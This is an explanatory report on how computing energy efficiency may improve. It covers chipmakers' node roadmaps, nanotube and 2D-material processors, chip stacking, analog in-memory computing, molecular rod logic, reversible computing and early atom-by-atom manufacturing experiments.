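TSMC and Intel publish targets for each generation. Customers can take the full speed gain, the full power reduction, or part of each. The A14 figures below come from TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the N2U and A13 figures mainly from an April announcement by TSMC (2026), and the 14A figures from Intel's *Accelerating AI and HPC with advanced technologies*.

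| Technology, and what it is compared with | Production | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 18A, with Intel 3 | Under way in 2026 | up to +18% | −38% | +30% |
| TSMC A16, with N2P | Around the end of 2026 | +8–10% | −15–20% | up to +10% |
| TSMC N2U, with N2P | 2028 | +3–4% | −8–10% | +2–3% |
| TSMC A14, with N2 | 2028 | +10–15% | −25–30% | nearly +20% |
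| Intel 14A, with 18A | About 2028 | +15–20% | −25–35% | +30% |
| TSMC A13, with A14 | 2029 | small gain | about −5% | 6% less area |

The dates for the nearest generations are fairly firm. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*, reports that TSMC released a nearly final design kit for A14 in November 2026. But Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* reported in April that A16 had slipped to 2027. TSMC now expects to start mass production of A16 around the end of 2026, but the first products will follow about a year later. TSMC says a generation like A14 takes five to seven years to develop and bring to high volume, so any technology that will matter before 2031 is probably already in development.

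The A14 step is the largest that TSMC has planned. A power cut of 25–30% means that each joule buys 1.33 to 1.43 times as many operations. N2 went into volume production at the end of 2025 and A14 is due in 2028, so suppose TSMC repeats the step every three years. Ten years then contain 3.3 steps, and the gain in efficiency is between

1.33^3.3 ≈ 2.6 and 1.43^3.3 ≈ 3.3.

Density would rise by a factor of about 1.8 in the same decade, compared with 32 under Moore's law.

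Chipmakers also give more optimistic figures. According to *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund*, on the German site Hardwareluxx, TSMC expects the energy efficiency of logic in high-performance chips to improve 2.3-fold from N3P, which entered production in late 2024, to A12, which is due in 2029 and adds back-side power to A14. That is 18% a year, or a factor of 5.3 in a decade, but it includes improvements to the chip designs as well as the transistors. Intel's two steps together give a 2.1- to 2.5-fold gain in about four years, which would be a factor of 7 to 10 in a decade. Intel is unlikely to keep up that pace, because introducing gate-all-around transistors and back-side power together, as it did in 18A, is a one-time step.

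The lower estimate fits recent AI chips best. A threefold gain in ten years is 10–13% a year, and 16-bit efficiency rose by about 12% a year between NVIDIA's H100 and Rubin. The estimate is also slightly better than the doubling by 2037 that Frank and Edwards took from the industry's older roadmap. Wong, Koch and Chiang, analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, are more pessimistic. They write in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (2026) that improvements in scaling, power and cost have "slowed to a crawl" even as demand for chips reaches a record.

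CFETs would mostly help with density. Wccftech describes a roadmap on which they appear in 2034 and eventually increase transistor density by up to 80%, while Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* puts them in the early 2030s. Their effect on energy looks smaller. If IBM's 70% gain over its own 2 nm chip is comparable with TSMC's figures, A14 will already provide more than half of that gain by 2028. Chips this dense would face the heat problem that Frank and Edwards identified for stacked silicon.

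### Processors without silicon channels

A shorter gate needs a thinner channel to stop leakage. Once silicon is only a few nanometres thick, electrons move through it much less easily, so the transistor carries too little current. imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* explains why researchers want to replace silicon with two-dimensional materials such as molybdenum disulfide. A single layer is about 0.7 nm thick and, in principle, conducts well however short the gate is. Carbon nanotubes have a similar advantage because each tube is a channel about 1 nm across.

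The first real processor of this kind was made from nanotubes, Kurzweil's favourite. In 2019 Gage Hills, Max Shulaker and colleagues at MIT built RV16X-NANO, a 16-bit processor that ran standard instructions and printed a greeting. Their main obstacle was that about a third of nanotubes grow as metals, which never switch off. A large circuit would have required 99.999999% of the tubes to be semiconducting. The group instead worked out which combinations of logic gates tolerate a metallic tube and designed the processor from those, so 99.99% was enough.

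A group at Peking University made a nanotube chip specifically for AI in 2024. Its 3,000 transistors formed a three-by-three grid of units that multiply and add 2-bit numbers and pass the results to their neighbours. The chip drew 295 microwatts while running a small neural network that recognised handwritten digits with up to 88% accuracy. Nobody has built an 8-bit version, but the group estimated from a simulation that one with 180 nm features, a size silicon factories reached around 1999, would perform about 10¹² operations per joule. Rubin performs nearly ten times as many, but its features are several generations smaller, so the estimate is respectable.

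In April 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai described WUJI, a 32-bit processor with molybdenum disulfide transistors. It handles one bit at a time, so adding two 32-bit numbers takes 32 clock cycles, or 32 milliseconds at its clock speed of 1 kHz. At 0.43 milliwatts, one addition uses about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ J. Rubin uses about 30 million times less energy for a 16-bit operation. WUJI contains only n-type transistors, so its circuits waste power even when they are not switching. Two months later, a group at Pennsylvania State University built a simpler computer with both n-type and p-type transistors, using tungsten diselenide for the p-type.

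| Chip | Year | Channel material | Transistors | Clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RV16X-NANO | 2019 | Carbon nanotubes | 14,700 | 1 MHz at most |
| Nanotube tensor processor | 2024 | Carbon nanotubes | 3,000 | 850 MHz (simulated, 8-bit version) |
| WUJI | 2025 | Molybdenum disulfide | 5,900 | 1 kHz |
| Penn State computer | 2025 | Molybdenum disulfide and tungsten diselenide | over 2,000 | 25 kHz at most |
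| NVIDIA H100 | 2022 | Silicon | 80 billion | 1.83 GHz |

The low clock speeds matter less than they seem to, because these groups used transistors micrometres long, and shorter ones would be faster. Yield is the harder problem. The Fudan group found that 99.77% of its test inverters (the simplest logic circuit) worked. At that rate, a block of 1,000 inverters has a 10% chance of being fault-free. A chip with 80 billion transistors would have an even chance of being fault-free only if fewer than one transistor in 100 billion failed. Manufacturers can tolerate some faults because they disable faulty sections and sell the rest, but they still need failure rates many orders of magnitude below WUJI's.

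The most important result of 2026 came from an industrial production line. In June, imec, TSMC and ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, announced n-type and p-type transistors made from two-dimensional materials on 300 mm wafers, the size that modern factories use. Neighbouring gates were 50 nm apart, close to the spacing in current silicon chips. *Post-silicon era gets closer* (James, 2026) reports that the gates were 28 nm long and that 94% of the devices worked. That yield is lower than Fudan's, but the transistors are about a hundred times shorter and were made with tools that chip factories already own. However, these are separate transistors, which the partners have not made into a processor. According to Wccftech's account of the roadmap, two-dimensional channels are due to enter production in 2043.

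### Putting memory on top of logic

Better transistors do little for the energy spent on moving data. A wire's capacitance is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F per metre, so charging a wire 20 mm long to 0.7 V takes

2 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 0.02 × 0.7² ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹² J.

Sending a 16-bit number across a large chip can take 3 × 10⁻¹¹ J, enough for about 70 operations on 16-bit numbers on Rubin. Fetching the number from a separate memory chip takes even more energy.

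This matters most when a language model generates text, because the chip has to read the model's weights (its learned numbers) again for every new piece of a word. Reading one 8-bit weight takes about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ J, while multiplying and adding with it takes 2 × 10⁻¹³ J on Rubin, 1/200 as much. Operators compensate by processing many users' requests together, so the chip reads each weight once and uses it many times. With 200 requests at a time, reading a weight would take as much energy as all the arithmetic done with it. Each request also has its own data in memory, which the others cannot share.

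Stacking chips shortens the connections between them. A connection straight down through a chip 50 micrometres thick is 400 times shorter than a 20 mm wire, and there is room for many more such connections than along a chip's edge. AI chips already use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacks of about a dozen memory chips, but the stacks sit beside the processor. TSMC plans a package for 2028 with about 10 large processor chips and 20 HBM stacks. In 2029 it expects to offer two A14 chips bonded face to face, with 1.8 times as many connections per unit of area as the N2 equivalent. Since 2022, AMD has sold processors made with the same basic method, with an extra layer of fast memory on top.

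Suppose data movement takes 60% of a chip's energy and stacking makes data movement ten times as efficient. The energy needed for the same work falls to 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of what it was, so the chip performs 2.2 times as many operations per joule. Even if data movement used no energy, the factor would be only 2.5, because the arithmetic would still use as much energy as before. The gain from stacking is about as large as seven years of transistor improvements, but a chipmaker can get most of it only once.

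Some researchers want to build a chip's layers directly on one another instead of bonding finished chips. The heat used to make silicon transistors would ruin the layer below, so the upper layers need transistors that can be made at low temperatures, such as those made from nanotubes. In December 2025 a team led from Stanford University presented a chip with nanotube transistors and resistive memory above silicon, which the American manufacturer SkyWater had made in its commercial factory. The team measured about four times the performance of a comparable flat chip and simulated a twelvefold gain for taller versions. The chip descends directly from the gas-sensing nanotube chip of 2017 and is the best sign so far that nanotubes might be used in silicon chips before they could replace silicon.

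Heat sets the limit on height. Take a stack of N layers with a cooler on top, where each layer produces heat q per unit of area and has thermal resistance R. The top layer must pass on the heat of all N layers, the next one that of N − 1, and so on down. The bottom layer is therefore hotter than the cooler by

qR × (N + (N − 1) + … + 1) = qR × N(N + 1)/2.

A stack of four equally active layers heats up 10 times as much as a single layer, and a stack of ten heats up 55 times as much. Heat is a bigger problem when the stack includes memory, which uses little power but loses its contents faster when warm. In late 2025 imec simulated an AI processor with four stacks of high-bandwidth memory on top of it instead of beside it, and found that the peak temperature would rise from about 70 °C to about 140 °C. Its engineers brought the simulated peak down to 71 °C with measures that included cooling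 both sides and halving the processor's clock speed. The slower clock made AI training steps take 28% longer, but imec judged that the denser package would still deliver more computation for its size.

Processors that spend most of their time waiting for memory would lose little from a slower clock, so they would benefit most from having memory stacked on top of them. Running several stacked layers of logic at full speed remains impractical unless each operation uses much less energy.

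### Computing inside the memory

Analog in-memory computing avoids moving the weights at all. A neural network mostly multiplies a list of inputs by a large table of weights. In the analog version, each weight is the conductance of a tiny resistor at a crossing in a grid of wires, and each input is a voltage on a row. By Ohm's law, the current through a resistor is its conductance multiplied by the voltage. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that flow into a column add up. The total current in column j is therefore

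I_j = G₁ⱼV₁ + G₂ⱼV₂ + … + GₙⱼVₙ,

which is one entry of the answer. A grid of 256 rows and 256 columns performs 65,536 multiplications and almost as many additions in a single step. Since a conductance cannot be negative, designers usually represent each weight as the difference between two resistors.

The resistors are made of materials that keep their state without power. In phase-change memory, for instance, a device's conductance depends on how much of a small piece of glass-like material has crystallised. IBM's 2023 test chip held 35 million such devices and performed up to 1.24 × 10¹³ operations per joule on a speech-recognition network. That is slightly more than Rubin performs at 8 bits, and IBM used a manufacturing process several generations older. But the analog chip's arithmetic is approximate, unlike Rubin's, which is exact to the stated number of bits.

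Precision is the main obstacle. Resistors never take exactly the conductance they are programmed to have, and in phase-change devices the conductance then drifts. Resistance in the wires lowers the voltage that distant devices receive. A converter must then turn the column currents back into digital values. The exact sum of 256 products of 8-bit inputs and 8-bit weights takes 24 bits, but each further bit at least doubles a converter's energy use, and quadruples it once thermal noise is the limit. Designers therefore keep about 8 bits and discard the rest. A converter with 10 more bits would use at least 1,000 times as much energy, far more than the grid saves.

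Two results from 2025 show ways around this. Researchers at IBM trained small language models, including one with 3.8 billion weights, while adding the kinds of noise that analog hardware produces. The models learned to tolerate the noise and performed about as well as versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs on digital hardware. However, the test used simulated noise, and analog chips would still have to compete with digital ones at low precision, where digital chips are also most efficient.

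Zhong Sun and colleagues at Peking University built a circuit that solves systems of equations with resistors that each store only 3 bits. It first produces a rough solution, then calculates the remaining error more precisely by splitting the numbers across several grids of resistors, and solves again for the correction. After a few rounds, it inverted a 16-by-16 matrix to 24-bit precision. The group estimates that larger versions could be 100 times as energy-efficient as digital processors of the same precision. The gain depends on the problem allowing repeated correction, as solving equations does. Most of a language model's computation is a series of multiplications, and their error can't be measured unless a digital processor also computes the exact answers.

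Training is harder for these chips than running a finished model. Training adjusts every weight slightly, many thousands of times, and the adjustments are often smaller than the resistor can reliably make. Writing a weight also takes far more time and energy than reading it, and many of these materials wear out after repeated writes.

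## Could computers built from molecular parts do far more?

Designers have calculated that a computer whose moving parts were single large molecules could perform thousands of times as many operations per joule as today's AI chips. They based this on the stiffness and friction of parts that nobody can yet make. The designs save most of their energy by not erasing bits, which does not require molecular parts. Engineers have begun to try this method in silicon, and a British test chip saved about 30% of its energy with it in 2025.

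### Rod logic

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler published the best-known design in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. It is a mechanical computer, in which the positions of rods about 1 nm wide represent bits. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, describes the basic mechanism, in which one rod either lets another slide past or blocks it. A gate works in four steps:

1. An input rod slides lengthwise into one of two positions, which stand for 0 and 1. The rod has a knob on its side.
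2. An output rod, also with a knob, crosses the input rod at right angles. In one position of the input rod, its knob stands in the way of the other knob. In the other position, the path is clear.
3. A clock mechanism pulls on the output rod through a spring. The rod slides if its path is clear. Otherwise it stays where it is and the spring stretches.
4. The output rod's position becomes an input to the next gate. Later the clock lets the rods return in reverse order, and the springs give back their energy.

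Suppose two input rods cross the same output rod, and each blocks it when set to 0. The output rod can move only if both inputs are 1. If a moved rod counts as 0 and an unmoved one as 1, this is a NAND gate, and engineers can build any logic function from NAND gates alone.

Drexler's benchmark design has a million such gates, 100,000 rods, 10,000 registers (memory cells) and a flywheel that stores energy between cycles. It would fit in a cube about 400 nm wide, run at about 1 GHz and use about 60 nW. Each gate would lose about 0.013 × 10⁻²¹ J per cycle, 1/220 of the Landauer limit. The gates could operate below the limit because it applies only to erasing information, which they do not do.

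The registers do. To clear one, the mechanism lowers a barrier so that a small ball can wander between the 0 and 1 positions, and a spring-loaded rod then pushes the ball back to 0. That push releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. The million gates account for

10⁶ × 10⁹ × 1.3 × 10⁻²³ = 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ W,

or 13 of the 60 nW. If every register clears one bit per cycle, the Landauer limit alone adds another 29 nW. The design has only one register for every hundred gates, yet the registers release more than twice as much heat.

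A billion instructions per second at 60 nW is about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ instructions per joule, or about 7,600 times Rubin's 16-bit FLOP per joule. The comparison is loose because an instruction on a general-purpose processor differs from a 16-bit FLOP, and Rubin is specialised for arithmetic.

### A megawatt in a cubic centimetre

Although each processor uses very little power, a block of them would be extremely hot. Dividing 60 nW by the volume of the cube gives about 10¹² W per cubic metre. A cubic centimetre is a millionth of a cubic metre, so it would release about a megawatt, as much as 550 Rubin chips at 1,800 W each. To carry that away while warming by 50 °C, water would have to flow through at

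10⁶ / (4,200 × 50) ≈ 4.8 kg per second,

or nearly five litres a second through a block the size of a sugar cube. Drexler's cooling system uses a refrigerant that flows through branching channels at close to the speed of sound.

Electronics packed as tightly would give off far more heat. Freitas calculates that molecular circuits with one gate per cubic nanometre, running at 10 GHz and moving one electron per bit, would release about 10¹⁸ W per cubic metre.

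The heat would limit how thickly the processors could be stacked, but it would not prevent their use. A single layer, 400 nm thick, would release about 40 W per square centimetre. An H100 releases about 86 W per square centimetre, which ordinary cooling systems can handle. A layer of 27 square centimetres would use about a kilowatt and carry out about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ instructions per second, about 4,000 times the number of 16-bit FLOP a Rubin performs per second. Frank argues in *Nanocomputer Systems Engineering* that once parts stop shrinking, designers will have to build upwards to fit more into the same space, and that only reversible computing can keep such a stack cool.

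### Undoing a calculation instead of erasing it

Frank explains reversible computing with three devices, A, B and C. A and C each hold a bit, and the circuit stores the result of A AND C in B. An ordinary circuit later erases this result by overwriting B. But the result isn't independent information, because it can be worked out from A and C. While A and C still hold their bits, a reversible circuit can use them to return B to 0 without erasing information.

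The Toffoli gate does so by flipping B if A and C are both 1 and otherwise leaving it alone. If B starts at 0, applying the gate once sets B to A AND C. Applying it again undoes any flip, so B returns to 0. Since the circuit never merges two different states into one, the Landauer limit does not apply.

A whole computation can work in the same way. In what Freitas calls a retractile cascade, the computer keeps all its inputs and intermediate results until it has the answer. It copies the answer to an output register, then runs every step backwards until only the inputs remain. It has to erase only the old contents of the output register. An ordinary processor erases 0.1 to 1 bit per gate in each cycle, while a retractile one might erase fewer than one bit per 10,000 gates.

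Avoiding erasure removes the minimum, but friction and electrical resistance remain. Both waste less energy when the machine runs slowly. An ordinary circuit turns CV² into heat each time it charges and discharges a capacitance C at voltage V. Suppose the power supply instead raises the voltage gradually over a time t. The current is then CV/t, and a resistance R releases

(CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV².

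Doubling t halves the heat. Engineers call this adiabatic switching. The same rule holds for a mechanical joint with drag proportional to speed. If the joint turns through an angle φ in time t, it loses kφ²/t as heat, where k is its drag coefficient.

Hannah Earley, co-founder of the British company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed reduces the energy by a factor of four. That factor applies to power, because each operation uses half the energy and the chip performs half as many per second. Two slow chips therefore do the work of one fast one for half the electricity, but the owner has to buy both. An H100 that runs at full power for five years uses about 31,000 kWh, which costs a few thousand dollars at industrial prices, while the chip itself costs tens of thousands. At those prices, buying a second chip to save electricity loses money, unless electricity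 is so scarce that the owner can't get more of it.

Running each computation forwards and then backwards also roughly doubles the number of steps, and the intermediate results take up memory until the computer undoes them. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for converting ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones, lists extra signal lines and unwanted outputs among the overheads. The tool calculates whether each circuit recovers enough energy to justify these overheads.

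*RENESIS* also points out that an adiabatic chip dissipates the full CV² for any bit it erases, because the charge has no path back to the power supply. For a typical signal on the industry roadmap, that is about 70,000 times the Landauer limit. If 1% of a circuit's operations still erase a bit and dissipate this much energy, reversible computing can reduce the circuit's energy use by a factor of 100 at most, however slowly the chip runs.

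Erasures limit molecular computers too. Suppose the cubic centimetre of rod logic ran at a hundredth of its normal speed. The gates' share of the heat would fall by a factor of 10,000, because they would perform a hundredth as many operations per second and each would lose a hundredth as much energy. If the other 47 nW per processor came entirely from erasure, it would fall only a hundredfold, and the block would still release about 8 kW. If there were no erasures and all other losses shrank like the gates' share, the block would release 100 W. Freitas reports an estimate by the American computer scientist Ralph Merkle that nearly reversible operation could reduce the energy used per instruction by at least a factor of 100, but with a slower clock.

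### A computer of links and joints

Merkle, Freitas and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints*, describe a design that replaces sliding rods with stiff bars (links) connected by pivots. It has two main mechanisms:

- A lock consists of two hinged parallelograms joined by a central link. Pushing either parallelogram sideways tilts the central link, which jams the other one. Either side can therefore move, but never both.
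- A balance is a bar with a pivot at each end and one in the middle, like the beam of a pair of scales. The clock pushes the middle. If a lock holds one end still, the other end has to move.

Each bit uses two links, one that moves for 0 and one that moves for 1. The input bits set the locks. The clock then pushes the balance, and the locks determine which end moves and which output link it pushes. Merkle and colleagues show how to combine these parts into every standard two-input gate, an adder and a memory. They also design a Fredkin gate, which swaps two bits if a third bit is 1 and undoes the swap when applied again. A four-phase clock moves the data along and isolates each group of links, so forces do not build up along a chain.

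In the molecular version, the links would be rigid carbon structures, and each pivot would turn on single chemical bonds between carbon atoms. Merkle and colleagues modelled part of a gate. That part has 120,695 atoms and measures about 27 × 32 × 7 nm, nearly 400 times the volume of one of Drexler's gates.

Computers built from molecular parts are attractive because they would have little friction. In a 2016 technical report, the same group calculated that each gate operation would lose 3.9 × 10⁻²⁶ J, about 1/74,000 of the Landauer limit. Hogg, Moses and Allis (2017), in *Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines*, simulated the rotary joint atom by atom. Its friction is so low that simulating the slowdown directly would take too much computer time, so they inferred the friction from the joint's random jostling, since the two are physically related. They tested this method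 on two nested carbon nanotubes, one rotating inside the other, and the result agreed with a direct measurement of how fast the simulated tube slowed down.

They found a drag coefficient of 2 × 10⁻³⁵ kg m²/s, about 3.6 times the value used to calculate the 2016 figure. That would raise the energy loss per gate to about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁵ J, still 1/20,000 of the Landauer limit. The nested nanotubes, which slide against each other, had 120 times as much friction as the joint.

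All these figures cover friction in the joints alone. Merkle and colleagues name several other losses that a real machine would have to avoid:

- The clock has to supply energy to move the parts and recover it afterwards, and some will be lost each time.
- Each joint has a slight preference for certain angles, so energy goes in and out as it turns.
- Joints that are close together affect each other and may increase the drag.
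- Any operation that erases a bit releases at least the Landauer limit.

The losses in the clock could easily be the largest. To check that the parts would not break, Merkle and colleagues assume that a mass of 9 × 10⁻²² kg moves back and forth 100 million times a second, at up to 6.28 m/s. Its kinetic energy at that speed is

½ × 9 × 10⁻²² × 6.28² ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻²⁰ J,

which is 450,000 times the calculated loss of 3.9 × 10⁻²⁶ J. If the clock failed to recover even a thousandth of this energy, it would waste hundreds of times as much as the joints do. Merkle and colleagues deliberately chose a large movement for this check, so a real gate might have less energy to recover, but the friction figure is best read as a lower bound.

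Seet, Ouldridge and Doye also regard kinetic energy as a central problem in *Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits* (2022), where they design and simulate their own molecular gates. Kinetic energy rises with the square of the clock speed, and mechanical parts generally recover less of it at higher frequencies, so the energy wasted per cycle grows faster than the square. They propose running the gates slowly enough that their kinetic energy is no higher than that of their random thermal motion. For the moving mass in the example above, that would mean about 34 MHz instead of 100 MHz.

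### Would the parts be reliable and fast enough?

At room temperature every atom vibrates, so a rod might slip past a knob that should stop it. The risk depends on how stiff the parts are. Thermal motion displaces a part with stiffness s by about √(kT/s). Merkle and colleagues calculate a sideways stiffness of 13 newtons per metre for one molecular joint, which gives a displacement of about 0.018 nm, or roughly a tenth of the length of a bond between carbon atoms. This is much less than the movement of several nanometres that distinguishes 0 from 1.

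Small displacements are common and large ones extremely rare, following the same exponential law as electrons leaking over a transistor's barrier. A processor with a million gates running at 1 GHz performs about 3 × 10²² gate operations a year. To limit errors to one a year, it would need a barrier of about 52 kT. A joint of that stiffness stores 52 kT of energy when displaced by 0.18 nm, so a gate with slightly more margin than that would be adequate. Long chains of links are more flexible than a single joint and would need wider margins.

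A transistor circuit must charge a gate to create its barrier, and ordinary chips lose that energy as heat every time they switch. In a mechanical gate, the barrier comes from the strength of the material, and maintaining it uses no energy while the gate stands still. A mechanical gate can therefore be reliable and still lose much less than kT, provided the clock recovers the energy it puts into moving the parts.

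Mechanical computers would be slower than electronic ones could be in theory. Atomic nuclei are thousands of times heavier than electrons, and a push travels through diamond at the speed of sound in diamond, about 10⁴ metres per second, while electrical signals can approach the speed of light. Freitas puts the fastest mechanical switching at about 50 picoseconds and expects electronic devices to be 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. But heat already prevents chip designers from using most of that speed. An H100's clock runs less than twice as fast as that of Drexler's benchmark. AI work also divides easily among many processors, so a slower clock matters less than for a task that must run one step at a time.

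The most serious objection is that these calculations describe machines that do not exist. Merkle and colleagues state that nobody has yet built a working system of this kind, and Hogg and colleagues call the necessary large-scale atomically precise manufacturing an unsolved problem. Much of the supporting work comes from a small circle of advocates. There is also a commercial interest, because a company, CBN Nano Technologies, owns the patent on the link design, *Mechanical computing systems* (2020). Seet and colleagues provide an independent check on the principle, but it is also a simulation.

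Experiments have tested only isolated pieces of such computers. In 1996 researchers made a reversible mechanical latch about 50 nm in size and moved it back and forth with the tip of an atomic force microscope. Freitas notes that it resembled one of Drexler's gates. Hogg and colleagues cite an experiment in which turning one crowded bond in a molecule on a surface took 5 × 10⁻²⁰ J, about 20 million times the loss that Merkle and colleagues calculate for one of their joints. This does not refute the calculation, because the bond was different and much stiffer, and a good mechanism might recover most of the work. However, the very low friction figures still have no direct experimental support.

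### Reversible computing in silicon

There is better evidence for reversible computing itself, because engineers can test it with ordinary transistors. Frank worked on reversible test circuits at MIT in the 1990s. The circuits lacked a power supply that could take back the charge, which a chip needs to reuse a meaningful amount of energy.

Vaire Computing addressed this with Ice River, a 22 nm CMOS test chip first tested in August 2025. Its power supply is an on-chip resonator, which works like an electrical pendulum, moving charge into the logic circuits and then drawing it back for the next cycle. In Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, Frank, who has since joined Vaire, says Ice River is the first chip to combine reversible logic with such a power supply.

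In May 2025, before that test, the company said that its components could halve the electricity needed for many computations. Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune that nobody had independently verified this. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, Ice River then achieved an energy-recovery factor of 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at 500 MHz. If the factor is the energy of conventional switching divided by the energy the chip used, the capacitors saved 44% and the adder 29%, which agrees with the saving of about 30% given in TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'*. The adder is the better guide to a useful chip because, unlike the capacitors, it does some computation.

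A saving of 29% is about what TSMC promises from moving one transistor generation, from N2 to A14. Ice River also uses a much older manufacturing process, and its adders are far simpler than an AI chip. Earley told eeNews Europe that Vaire had concentrated on the resonator and kept the logic simple because it had few engineers. Vaire's second chip is meant to compete on performance, power and area. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire is "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Another engineer interviewed by Science News expects the technology to take a long time to become mainstream, partly because adiabatic circuits are slow.

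Slowing a silicon chip reduces the energy used per operation only up to a point. Below a certain speed, the extra leakage during each operation outweighs the energy saved by switching more slowly. Mechanical gates have no equivalent of leakage, which is one reason their calculated losses are so much lower.

Other circuits may recover more energy than Ice River does. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) describes one that stores energy in inductors between clock cycles. In its analysis, the logic and the resistors that steady it turn only about 1/30 of the incoming energy into heat and recycle the rest. In the older *Nanocomputer Systems Engineering*, Frank projected that by the middle of this century reversible computers would be thousands of times more cost-effective than conventional ones for most demanding work. Energy recovery is only one part of cost-effectiveness, but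 it would have to double about every 2.6 years to rise from the adder's 1.41 in 2025 to 1,000 by 2050.

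## How close is manufacturing atom by atom?

Nobody can yet make the parts of a molecular computer, but researchers have begun to carry out the kind of chemical step needed to make them. In 2025 and 2026 the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies reported that it had removed single atoms from a silicon surface and placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites by pressing a molecule against the surface. Its largest carbon pattern has 18 atoms, while a rod-logic computer would have about five billion. To make useful amounts of anything this way, a manufacturer would need trillions of tools working at once, and perhaps machines that build more machines. Outside living cells, nobody has shown that either can work with such control over each atom.

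### What Drexler and Smalley disagreed about

The American physicist Richard Feynman raised the idea in a 1959 talk, "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom". He argued that the laws of physics allow people to arrange atoms one by one, and that only the size of their tools had stopped them. Drexler turned this into a proposal in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* and added the calculations in *Nanosystems*. He described an assembler, a machine with tiny arms that would hold reactive molecules and press them against a growing product. The position of the arm would determine where each new bond formed. Making or breaking chosen chemical bonds by mechanically positioning reactive molecules is called mechanosynthesis.

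The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, an American chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the football-shaped carbon molecule C₆₀. He was enthusiastic about nanotechnology in the broad sense. According to Zyvex Labs' *Molecular Nanotechnology*, he told the US Congress in 1999 that its effects would at least equal those of microelectronics, medical imaging, computer-aided engineering and man-made polymers combined. But in a 2001 article for Scientific American, he argued that Drexler's assembler could not work, for two reasons:

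- **Fat fingers.** Between 5 and 15 atoms near the site take part in a typical reaction. An assembler would have to control all of them, and a space one nanometre across has no room for that many manipulators.
- **Sticky fingers.** The atoms of a manipulator would bond to the atom it was carrying, so it could not always let go.

Drexler replied that his design had no fingers. An arm would hold one end of a reactive molecule through an ordinary chemical bond, and the other end would react with the product. The neighbouring atoms would move as they do in any reaction, without separate control. He cited the ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins by bringing molecules together in a set order.

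In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, which rules out many of the materials Drexler wanted to make. He argued that without something like an enzyme, pushing two molecules together along a few directions would not reliably cause the intended reaction. Drexler maintained that precise positioning could replace the enzyme by keeping reactive molecules away from everything except their target.

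There was little experimental evidence at the time. In 2003 a Japanese group used the tip of an atomic force microscope to pull a chosen silicon atom out of a surface by mechanical force alone, and to put an atom into an empty site. This showed that positional control of strong bonds was possible, but not that anyone could do it reliably or with a designed tool.

The US National Research Council reviewed the question for Congress in *A Matter of Size* (2006) and did not fully support either man. It accepted that theorists could calculate how such manufacturing systems would perform, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency they would achieve in practice. It recommended funding research that linked the theoretical models to experiments.

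### A molecule as the tool

A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp metal tip just above a surface and measures the small current that crosses the gap. The current falls about tenfold when the gap widens by 0.1 nm, so the microscope can map the height of individual atoms. But the tip is a poor chemical tool, because operators rarely know which atoms are at its end, and those atoms can change whenever the tip touches something.

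In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) solve this problem by making the probe blunt and putting the sharp points on the sample. For the probe, they etch a silicon pyramid about 0.2 mm tall and heat it to 1,200 °C, which leaves a clean, flat terrace of crystalline silicon at the top, tens of nanometres across. This terrace is the building site. They scatter tall molecules over a silicon wafer that faces it. When the probe passes over a molecule, that molecule acts as the sharp tip and produces an image of the terrace. An operator can inspect and alter a site with one molecule, then check the result with another.

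Each molecule has about 50 atoms. Its core is a rigid cage of carbon atoms with one germanium atom at the top, and three flexible legs bond the cage to the wafer. A pair of carbon atoms stands on the germanium, capped by a protective iodine atom. The operator prepares the tool away from the building site by applying a voltage to remove the iodine. This leaves the exposed carbon atom with an unpaired electron, so it bonds readily to other atoms.

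The reaction uses no voltage. The operator lines up the molecule with its target and brings the two surfaces together, going 0.05 nm deeper on each attempt, until the image changes. Calculations for removing a hydrogen atom show why this works. When the gap is 0.1 nm too wide, the hydrogen would have to cross an energy barrier of 1.2 electronvolts (eV) to reach the molecule. The experiments took place at 4.4 K, where the thermal energy, kT, is about 0.0004 eV, so heat would almost never carry it across. As the gap narrows, the barrier disappears. The hydrogen moves to the molecule, where its energy is about 2 eV lower, and stays there when the surfaces separate.

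### What the experiments achieved

Barrera and colleagues removed hydrogen from silicon. The company then published two more papers. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, placed carbon on silicon with a protective layer of hydrogen. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, worked on bare silicon.

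| Operation | Source | Temperature | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | Barrera and colleagues | 4.4 K | 27 of 28 | 96% |
| Remove a second one nearby | Barrera and colleagues | 4.4 K | 24 of 24 | 100% |
| Place a carbon pair | Cowie and colleagues | 4 K | 184 of 197 | 93% |
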